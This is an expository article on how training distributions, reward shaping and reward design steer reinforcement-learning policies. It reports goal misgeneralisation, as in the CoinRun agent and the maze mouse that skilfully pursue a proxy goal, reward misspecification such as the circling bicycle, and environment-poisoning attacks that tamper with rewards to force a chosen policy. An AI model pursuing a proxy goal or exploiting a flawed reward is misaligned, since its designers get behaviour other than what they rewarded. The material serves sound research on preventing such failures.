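# Choosing training distributions to steer reinforcement-learning policies: domain randomisation, curricula and the limits of reward shaping

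## Background: policies, levels and the distribution they are drawn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make actions with good consequences more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play video games, robots that walk and handle objects, and language models that write code and operate software. The designer of such a system chooses both the reward and the training distribution, which is the set of situations in which the system can earn that reward and how often each one comes up. Even when the reward is exactly right, the training distribution can determine what the system learns.

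### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the environment's current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes its weights. In many problems the agent observes only part of the state, and the policy has to work from those observations. For example, a robot's camera captures only what is in front of it.

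An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the probability of an episode as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action and the probability of what the environment does next. The policy controls only the action probabilities. The environment sets the other factors, so choosing the environment partly determines which episodes the policy learns from.

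The score of an episode is its return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when it is close to 1. In a task with a single reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the end on its tenth move has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, while one that needs twenty moves has a return of about 0.83. Discounting therefore favours short routes without a separate penalty for slowness. Because most episodes involve chance, training aims to maximise the expected return V(π), the average over many runs.

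### Levels and the distribution over them

A maze generator can produce a great many mazes, and a policy for just one of them is seldom of much use. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed describing such a family of mazes as a single environment with some parameters, written θ, left open. Each setting of θ gives one fully specified situation, called a level, a term borrowed from video games. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the positions of walls in a maze and the friction coefficients in a physics simulation as examples of these parameters. The rest of the environment can stay the same from level to level, as the rules of movement and the reward function do in most maze experiments, but it need not. In the more general scheme of *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*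 (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the parameter may alter the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward, and only the set of available actions is fixed.

Let Λ be a distribution over levels, that is, the probability with which each level comes up. The standard training objective is the average return over levels drawn from it:

V(π; Λ) = E_{θ∼Λ} [ V(π; θ) ]

The training program draws a level, runs the policy on it, updates the network and draws again. The objective is the average return across levels, with each level weighted by its probability. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a level that comes up once in ten thousand draws can change the objective by at most one ten-thousandth, however badly the policy does there.

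One example is Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games that OpenAI built to study this problem. A single number, the seed, determines each level. Researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels and then measure its performance on the full range of seeds, most of which were not used in training. To perform well, the policy must generalise across levels, which *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes from generalising across the states within one level.

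Return is a poor guide to how well a policy is doing on a given level, because some levels offer more than others. Regret corrects for this by comparing the policy with the best one possible on that level:

G(π; θ) = max_{π′} V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If walls enclose the goal of a maze, every policy has zero return and zero regret, since no policy could do better. If the goal is two moves away and the policy misses it, the return is still zero but the regret is about 0.99. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which a shortest-path calculation gives for a small maze but which is unknown in most other problems. Using the formula also means assuming that the policy can tell levels apart, because no single policy can have zero regret on two levels that look alike but require opposite turns.

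### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an example simple enough to follow by hand. A mouse can move up, down, left or right in a 13 by 13 grid, where about a quarter of the squares are walls. The only reward is +1 for reaching the cheese, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches it or after 128 steps. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d moves, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). The policy sees the whole map, including the cheese. The paper adapts its maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which put the cheese in the upper right corner; in the newer version it is usually in the top left.

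The designer has chosen a reward and a supply of mazes. The reward is correct, since the mouse should get the cheese and is rewarded for doing so. Suppose one policy takes the shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is, and another takes the shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese. In a maze with the cheese in that corner, both policies make the same moves, earn the same return and have zero regret. If all the training mazes are like this, the policies have the same average return, which gives no basis for selecting one over the other. If one maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere, the corner policy loses at most 0.001 of average return, and a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum may never close that gap.

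If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 169 squares after training, it will be in the corner in one maze out of 169. In most of the others, the corner policy goes to the empty corner without passing the cheese, and its regret is the full γ^(d−1). Heading for the corner is known as a proxy goal, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one on most training levels.

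Training could produce either of the two policies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on accidents such as its random starting weights. A designer has little control over either of these but can choose the training mazes, and the two policies earn different returns in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. In experiments with this maze, policies learned to head for the corner when such levels were too rare.

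### How deployment can differ from training

The deployment distribution gives the probability of each situation once the policy is in use. Any difference between it and the training distribution is a distribution shift. For robots, which mostly learn in simulation, *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) lists object mass, friction, the camera and motor wear among the things that can differ on the real machine. It separates these from noise, such as sensor error or shifting wind, which varies from step to step within one level. The paper focuses on the average return, under the deployment distribution, of the policy that is best under the training distribution, which the training objective does not include.

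Some shifts are much harder for a policy to handle than others. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. In training, one setting varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A deployment level with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 lies inside the training range, though that exact friction value may never have come up. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 combines two values that occurred in training, but never together. Friction 0.2 lies outside the training range.

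A policy may also face situations of a new kind, such as those containing a type of object that was absent from training. Types of object have no natural order, so a new one can't be placed inside or outside a range. For example, a policy trained on one level of a dungeon game may meet creatures on the next that resemble nothing it has seen. For the mouse, a new arrangement of walls would be inside the training range, a much larger grid would be outside it, and a locked door would be of a new kind.

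Kirk and colleagues rank new values inside the training range as the easiest case and unseen categories as the hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard policy to generalise correctly outside what training covered, and look instead to prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during use. They were writing in 2021, mainly about policies that learn from scratch. A pretrained language model already has a good deal of prior knowledge, so their conclusion applies to it only in part. The designer can also widen the training range in advance, so that a friction of 0.2 that would have fallen outside it now falls inside. Domain randomisation uses this approach, drawing such parameters at random for each episode.

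The moved cheese fits the scheme awkwardly. If every training maze had its cheese in the corner, cheese elsewhere is outside the training range. But if one maze in a thousand had it elsewhere, deployment contains no new situations, and only the frequencies have changed. This kind of shift is easy to miss because a list of the training situations would show no gap.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong aim

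Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can fail under distribution shift. In a capability generalisation failure, the policy no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it remains capable but pursues something other than what the reward was for. In their best-known example, an agent plays CoinRun, a Procgen game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still made its way skilfully to the end and often skipped the coin.

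Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, a partner bot, the "expert", visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view of the world vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent still got around the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the bot to one wrong sphere after another, even though it could observe the negative reward for each mistake. Because it was competent, it did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1.

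Both failures can occur without a mistake in the reward, and neither definition requires the network to contain anything like a desire. The behaviour only has to look like the pursuit of some goal. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require the policy to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task. Otherwise, they would call it a failure of capability. This condition is sensible, but it makes the label harder to apply because someone has to do the tuning to find out whether the policy meets it.

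The distinction matters to the designer because the two failures call for different repairs. A mouse that bumps against a wall until time runs out and a mouse that runs past the cheese to an empty corner both have a return of zero, so the designer cannot tell them apart by score alone. More varied levels are a natural remedy for lost competence, but the CoinRun agent learned the wrong aim even though the layout of its levels changed from one episode to the next. Those levels lacked variation in the position of the coin.

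### The same terms for language models

The same vocabulary applies, loosely, to language models. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state is the history of the interaction so far, an action is a piece of text such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call, and the task prompt drawn at the start of the episode corresponds to θ. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2026) train agents on long computer tasks in *ARISE*. They specify each task by an instruction, an execution environment and the available tools, and score the result with a checker made for that task. A level is thus a task prompt with its tools and checker, and the objective is again an average over a distribution of levels. Unlike the mazes, where cheese is always worth +1, each of these tasks has its own checker, so the people who write the tasks also write part of the reward. Industry usage is looser. Barber and Denain gathered the views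 of 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They call the prompt and its grader a "task" and the available actions and their surroundings an "environment", and concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

Training typically compares several attempts by the model at the same task. The common formula, given in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes text like that of the successful attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero, and as Feng and colleagues point out, the task then uses computation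 without giving the model any contrast to learn from. A task can therefore be useless early in training, when every attempt fails, become useful as the model improves, and stop being useful once every attempt passes.

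## Deciding whether a change of reward can fix the behaviour

If a policy misbehaves, its designer can retrain it with a different reward or on different levels. Changing the reward may take a few lines of code, while new levels may need a new simulator, so it helps to know in advance whether a new reward could fix the behaviour.

### What a new reward can do

The most encouraging result about rewards comes from *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), which studies an attacker who tampers with rewards or transition probabilities to make an agent learn a particular policy. The same mathematics applies to a well-meaning designer. The result assumes that the environment is ergodic, which here implies that every policy keeps returning to every state, and that the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited run. Under these assumptions,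 for any deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), some change of reward makes that policy the best one, by whatever margin the designer chooses.

Finding the smallest such change is an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the new rewards, one for each pair of state and action, which should stay as close as possible to the old ones. The constraints require the target policy to beat, by the chosen margin, every policy that differs from it in exactly one state. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it then beats every other policy by the same margin. With 100 states and two actions, this leaves 100 constraints instead of about 10³⁰.

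Because the transitions stay fixed, each policy visits each state with a fixed frequency, so every constraint is linear in the unknown rewards. The problem is therefore a convex programme, which standard software solves efficiently. It always has a solution, because the designer can leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and lower the reward for every other action until taking it no longer increases the return.

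Changing the dynamics instead of the rewards is harder and sometimes impossible. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies have the same average reward whatever the dynamics, so changing the dynamics can't make the target policy better than the others. In a test with four states in a row, the target policy was to go right everywhere, and each action had its intended effect 90% of the time. Reward changes worked at every margin tested, from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes. No change of dynamics worked for margins above 0.85. An extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted returns and finds that changing rewards and dynamics together can require less overall change than changing either alone.

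A designer can seldom use this theorem directly, because it requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities and the right action in every state. A designer who knew all that would have little need for reinforcement learning. Often the designer knows only that certain actions are unacceptable. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) shows that finding the smallest reward change that rules out such actions is NP-hard, even approximately, so no fast general method is known. The problem is hard because exponentially many policies may avoid the forbidden actions, and the designer has to find one that a small change can induce.

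The theorem also concerns which policy is best, but an agent may not learn that policy. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, point out that when rewards are noisy, an agent can get stuck in a local optimum even with added guidance. They also argue that some goals require changing the environment's physics.

The ergodicity assumption matters most for the choice of training levels. It fails for a mouse that walks straight to a corner, because the mouse never sees most of the maze and cannot move to a different one. Banihashem and colleagues drop the assumption, so they require the agent to match a target policy only in the states that policy visits.

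### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping usually has a more modest aim, which is to help the agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form the extra reward must take. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional reward:

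F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these additions is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, and in an episode that ends, the designer can make it zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

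On a path from A to B to a goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the original return from A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With Φ(A) = 0.5, Φ(B) = 0.8 and Φ(goal) = 0, the move from A to B earns a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the move from B to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The shaped return is 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the original 0.9 minus Φ(A). An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal has an original return of 0.9³ = 0.729 and a shaped return of 0.229. The detour lowers the return by 0.171 with or without shaping, but shaping gives the agent some reward on its first move, before it has ever found the goal.

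The condition that the final state must have zero potential is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Under shaping, the first ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The same problem arises when a time limit cuts an episode short, because the agent's state at that point counts as final. In a maze with a limit of 128 steps, the designer therefore has to treat the potential as zero at the cut-off, wherever the mouse is. The same square can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

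Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change of reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding a constant, can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms. In one, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

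Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. The total reward for a step forward and a step back rises from −2 to 1, so an agent that keeps repeating the pair eventually collects more than the 100 available at the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 from each state to the next, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the total is −2 again.

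In Q-learning, potential-based shaping amounts to a choice of initial estimates. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and corrects an entry after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011, first published in 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but Φ(s) is added to all its initial estimates for each state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections, so their estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action. Any rule that chooses by comparing actions therefore gives the same choice in both.

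*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for this equivalence as unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. For tabular learners, this requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, since two learners with the same action probabilities will, on average, generate the same experience. A neural network has no table of values to which the designer could add Φ(s), so the equivalence is a less reliable guide there.

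Poor initial value estimates can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In experiments on a 25 by 25 grid, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depended on the initial estimates even when the potential was the true optimal value of each state. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so that designers don't have to choose one by hand.

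Potential-based shaping may help if the wanted behaviour already earns the highest return but the agent has not found it. If some unwanted behaviour earns more, this kind of shaping will preserve the problem, and the designer needs to change the reward in a way that alters which policy is best.

### When every reward gives two policies the same return

Some failures are beyond the reach of any reward. The argument has two premises:

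1. A policy's expected return in training is a sum over states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking that action in that state, multiplied by how often the policy does so, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure.
2. If two policies act alike in every training state that either of them reaches, they have the same occupancy measure.

It follows that the two policies have the same return under every possible reward function, so no reward can favour one over the other.

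The first premise is a standard identity, which Banihashem et al. and Rakhsha et al. both use to define a policy's score. The second can be shown one step at a time. Both policies begin from the same distribution of starting states and take the same actions there, so they reach the same next states with the same probabilities. They act alike in those states too, and so on to the end of the episode. "State" here has to include everything that distinguishes one level from another, such as the position of the cheese. The argument also holds for rewards that depend on the whole history of an episode, because the two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

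When every training maze has its cheese in the corner, the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking policies behave the same way. The designer could raise the reward for the cheese to 100, penalise each step, or add a potential based on the distance to the cheese, but each change would affect both policies equally. The distance to the cheese is also the distance to the corner in these mazes, so a reward for approaching the cheese also rewards approaching the corner.

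This condition is stricter than the one that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use to classify levels. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On such a level, the existing reward gives no signal against pursuing the proxy goal optimally. But two optimal policies may still behave differently, for instance by taking different routes of equal length, and a new reward could separate them by rewarding one route more. Some reward can separate the policies unless they behave identically.

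The argument is also consistent with the theorem of Rakhsha and colleagues. In an ergodic environment every policy reaches every state, so any two different policies act differently in some state that both reach. The condition in the second premise therefore never holds, and a reward can always separate the two policies.

When two policies earn the same training return, the network's inductive biases determine which one the agent learns, and a new reward could change the course of learning enough to alter the outcome. Early in training, an agent enters many states that neither finished policy would visit, and shaping affects what it learns there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave such biases out of their theory, which establishes only that a policy with the wrong aim is possible. A designer might therefore be lucky with a new reward, but the direction of its effect is hard to predict, and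 the designer could not tell from the training returns whether it had worked, since they are the same for both policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite work that tries to influence the bias more deliberately by describing the task to the agent in words, which changes what the policy observes but not the reward.

A better objection is that a new reward may change which states the agent visits. Two policies for a household robot might differ only in what they would do behind a closed door that neither opens. If the designer rewards the robot for opening the door, both policies become worse than a third that goes through, and the reward can then shape what the robot does on the other side. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, rely on this effect. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), includes a method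 in which the agent learns its own reward signal with the help of such bonuses.

This objection holds whenever the agent's actions can bring about the missing situation. But the mouse could collect bonuses for exploring every square of its maze and would still find the cheese in the corner each time, because the maze generator put it there before the episode began. Only the designer can change where the generator puts the cheese. Other conditions, such as the weather around a robot, may also be outside the agent's control during an episode.

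### Scaling the reward or resampling the levels

A reward can favour one of the two policies over the other if they behave differently on even a few levels in the training distribution. The designer can give those levels more influence by multiplying their rewards or by drawing them more often, and the two methods are equivalent in expectation.

Let p(θ) be the probability of drawing level θ, and suppose the designer multiplies all rewards on that level by w(θ). Its return, and hence its contribution to the average, is multiplied by the same factor:

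Σ p(θ) w(θ) V(π; θ) = Z × Σ q(θ) V(π; θ)

where Z = Σ p(θ) w(θ) and q(θ) = p(θ) w(θ) / Z. The sum on the right is the average return when levels come from the distribution q with their original rewards. The constant Z is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which is best and only changes the size of the training updates.

If 1% of levels are decisive and the designer multiplies their rewards by ten, their total weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, the same as if they made up 10% of the draws. Their share of the total weight is only 0.10/1.09, or 9.2%, because the other levels keep a weight of 0.99 instead of falling to 0.90. Multiplying the rewards by eleven would bring the share to exactly 10%.

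Resampling and reweighting can behave quite differently in practice, because training works from samples. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared them for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. They found that both methods give the same average update, but that reweighting has a much larger variance when a group's actual share of the data is far from the desired share, because it makes rare, large corrections instead of frequent, small ones. By their formula, if a group is raised from 1% to an effective 10%, it contributes ten times as much to the mean squared update under reweighting as under resampling.

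Large corrections can push a network out of a good solution. In one of their examples, a model with a single parameter has its best solution at 1 and a worse one at −1. The group of data that favours the better solution should have a weight of 60% but makes up only 10% of the samples. With reweighting, a run that began at 1.1 could end up at −1 after a few steps, whereas a run with resampling stayed close to 1 even though it began further away, at 2.0. This is a toy problem, but they report the same advantage for resampling in regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning task of predicting returns.

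Some training methods, such as the formula described earlier for language models, remove the effect of scaling. That formula standardises the rewards within a group of attempts at one task. If the designer multiplies every reward for that task by ten, the mean and standard deviation also become ten times larger, so the final scores do not change. To give the task more influence, the designer has to present it more often or change the formula.

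Neither kind of emphasis helps if the decisive levels are missing from the training distribution. A level with probability zero contributes nothing to the average, whatever its reward, and resampling existing levels can't produce it, so the designer has to build new ones.

A very small probability can be almost as bad. If one level in 100,000 is decisive, a million training episodes will contain about ten. Giving them a 10% share through reward alone would mean multiplying their reward by about 11,000, so the network would receive around ten very large updates separated by long stretches without any. If the policy goes for the corner and reaches the cheese on only 5% of its attempts at such levels, there is a 60% chance that all ten attempts fail, in which case their return is zero and multiplying it has no effect.

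Replaying the same ten levels would give the agent more attempts and smaller updates, but it could learn the route through each maze without learning to look for the cheese. A generator that places the cheese away from the corner in 10% of mazes would supply about 100,000 decisive levels in the same million episodes, most or all of them different. The theoretical equivalence therefore matters most when decisive levels are common enough to provide varied experience but too rare to have much influence on the average.

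### A diagnostic procedure

Before changing the reward, a designer who has seen a policy fail can ask three questions about the situation in which it failed.

1. **Does the situation occur in training?** Search the training levels for it, and check whether the agent's own actions could lead to it. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, the answer would have been no. If the situation is missing and the agent cannot bring it about, no reward will reliably fix the failure, and the designer should add levels that contain it.

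2. **Is it rewarded correctly there?** Run both the wanted behaviour and the observed behaviour on such a level and compare their returns. For the bicycle, circling would have come out ahead of riding to the goal. If the unwanted behaviour earns at least as much, correct the reward before adding more of these levels, which would otherwise reinforce the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on the levels that expose a proxy goal, but caution that rewards may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases.

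3. **How often does it occur?** Multiply its share of the levels by the number of training episodes, then count how many of the resulting levels are different and how many attempts at them succeed. If they number in the thousands and the agent sometimes succeeds, a moderate increase in their reward may be enough. If there are only ten, the designer needs to generate more.

If the policy still fails in a situation that is common in training and correctly rewarded, that situation may be too hard for the agent to learn as presented. Potential-based shaping can help, as can starting with easier levels.

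## When states evolve in ways the reward cannot control

Unlike the position of the cheese, many conditions outside an agent's control change while it is acting. Rain starts and stops, traffic builds up, and customers come and go. A designer who wants a policy to spend more of its training in some of these conditions might try giving more reward there. Whether this can work depends on which state distributions the environment allows.

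### The flow equation

Let d(s, a) be a policy's occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. It satisfies the flow equation, given here in the form used by Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*:

Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

The left side is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in s′. On the right, ρ(s′) is the probability that an episode starts in s′, and the sum counts arrivals in s′ from every state. The agent can only be in a state if it started there or has just moved there.

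Any non-negative d that satisfies this equation for every state is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the equation describes exactly the distributions that the agent can reach. The start states and the transition probabilities fix this set, and the reward does not appear in the equation. The return is proportional to Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), so the reward affects only which distribution in the set has the highest return.

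Suppose a gardening robot works on ground that is either dry or wet. On each step, dry ground turns wet with probability 0.1 and wet ground dries with probability 0.4, whatever the robot does. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the discount and the start term drop out. If w is the share of time the ground is wet, the equation becomes

w = 0.1 (1 − w) + 0.6 w

which gives w = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The ground is wet 20% of the time under every policy, and therefore under every reward. A bonus of 1,000 for each wet step would raise the average reward of every policy by 200 and change nothing else.

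Suppose the robot also has a sprinkler that raises the probability of dry ground becoming wet from 0.1 to 0.3. If it always uses the sprinkler on dry ground, the ground is wet 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 43% of the time. By using it on only some dry steps, the robot can reach any figure between 20% and 43%. If the ground will be wet 60% of the time in deployment, no reward can reproduce that in training, because no policy can keep the ground wet that often.

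The designer could still multiply the reward on wet steps. Without the sprinkler, a factor of six would give those steps 60% of the total weight (0.2 × 6 = 1.2, against 0.8 for the dry steps). But scaling rewards is equivalent to resampling only for whole levels, because within an episode the robot can shift work from one state to another. If it could prune a hedge now or after the next shower, a sixfold reward would lead it to wait. Also, 80% of its experience would still be dry.

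### Why an ordinary reward selects extremes

The flow equation is linear in d, so the reachable occupancy measures form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The return is also linear in d, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy is optimal whatever the reward. The reward changes of Rakhsha and colleagues can make any chosen deterministic policy the best one, which means they can put the maximum return at any chosen corner.

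This is a problem when the designer wants something in between. To keep the ground wet 30% of the time, the robot would have to use the sprinkler on about 36% of dry steps. Rewarding wet ground makes it always use the sprinkler, and adding a large enough penalty for water makes it stop entirely. At the penalty where the two balance, every pattern of use gives the same reward, so keeping the ground wet 30% of the time is optimal, but so is any other share from 20% to 43%. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward can capture some goals, such as visiting all state-action pairs as evenly as possible.

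Convex reinforcement learning avoids this problem by replacing the linear return with a convex function of the occupancy measure, such as its distance from a target. One version is state-marginal matching, in which the designer specifies a target distribution over states and training minimises the divergence between the policy's state distribution and that target. Zahavy and colleagues turn such problems into a repeated game between two algorithms. The first sets a reward according to how the average occupancy so far differs from the target, and the second, an ordinary reinforcement learner, maximises that reward.

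With a 30% target, the first algorithm would reward wet ground while the running average was below 30% and dry ground while it was above. The learner would switch between always and never using the sprinkler, and the average would settle at 30% with the sprinkler on in about 44% of rounds. The solution is the average over these policies, and the last policy alone may be far from the target. With suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. These methods are only a partial remedy because they choose from the same set of reachable distributions, so with a 60% target they would end up at 43%.

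### Tasks that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask a related question about behaviour. Given a set of deterministic policies that the designer finds acceptable, can a reward make all of them optimal and every other policy worse? They consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier.

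Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward makes exactly those four optimal. A smaller case with two states and two actions shows why. Suppose the agent should take a different action in each state, and either way of assigning the actions is acceptable. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which take the same action everywhere, are also optimal.

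How much this matters depends on how the designer defines the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markov with respect to the environment's own state space. If the designer adds the agent's last move to the state, a reward for repeating it solves the grid problem. The designer can also use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of such signals, but gives no algorithm for checking its conditions.

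Impossible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. If the environment is known, a linear programme can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

Their result most relevant to training distributions is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, while no single reward works in all of them. A designer who adds new levels therefore can't assume that the old reward still expresses the task. If the state identifies the level, the reward can differ between levels. This solves the problem, but the designer then has to write a reward for each kind of level.

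### State that runs on its own

The rain in the first version of the garden is an example of exogenous state, a part of the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by splitting the state into an exogenous part x and a remainder e, such that

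P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor. The exogenous part can influence everything else, as when rain makes a robot slip, but the robot cannot influence the rain. A maze layout is the limiting case, in which x stays the same for the whole episode.

Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up learning by removing the part of the reward that the agent cannot affect. If the reward is the sum of this exogenous part and a part that depends on the agent, the expected return splits in the same way. The exogenous part of the expected return is the same under every policy, so removing it leaves the best policy unchanged and usually makes the training signal less noisy. They tested this on a mobile-phone network, where the reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth and much of its variation came from how many people were using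 their phones.

In a simulator built from five days of data on 105 cells, learners that estimated and removed the exogenous reward converged in 165 steps. An ordinary Q-learner had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. Removing the exogenous reward can make learning harder when it tends to move in the opposite direction to the rest of the reward, because the two then partly cancel and the total is less noisy than the part the agent can influence.

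Cleaning the reward this way helps the agent learn from the rain it gets, but does not bring more rain. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) analyse agents that already know how their actions affect the controllable part of the state and only have to learn how the exogenous part evolves. Such an agent needs no exploration bonus, because its actions do not affect the exogenous process. The total return it loses while learning depends mainly on the number of exogenous states, and only logarithmically on the number of controllable states and actions.

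A designer cannot use the reward to control parts of the state that the policy's actions don't affect. One of Maran and colleagues' examples is a dam controller, which sets how much water to release but has no influence on how much flows in. If the training data cover ten years without a flood, the controller has not been trained on one, however large the penalty for overflow and however much it explores.

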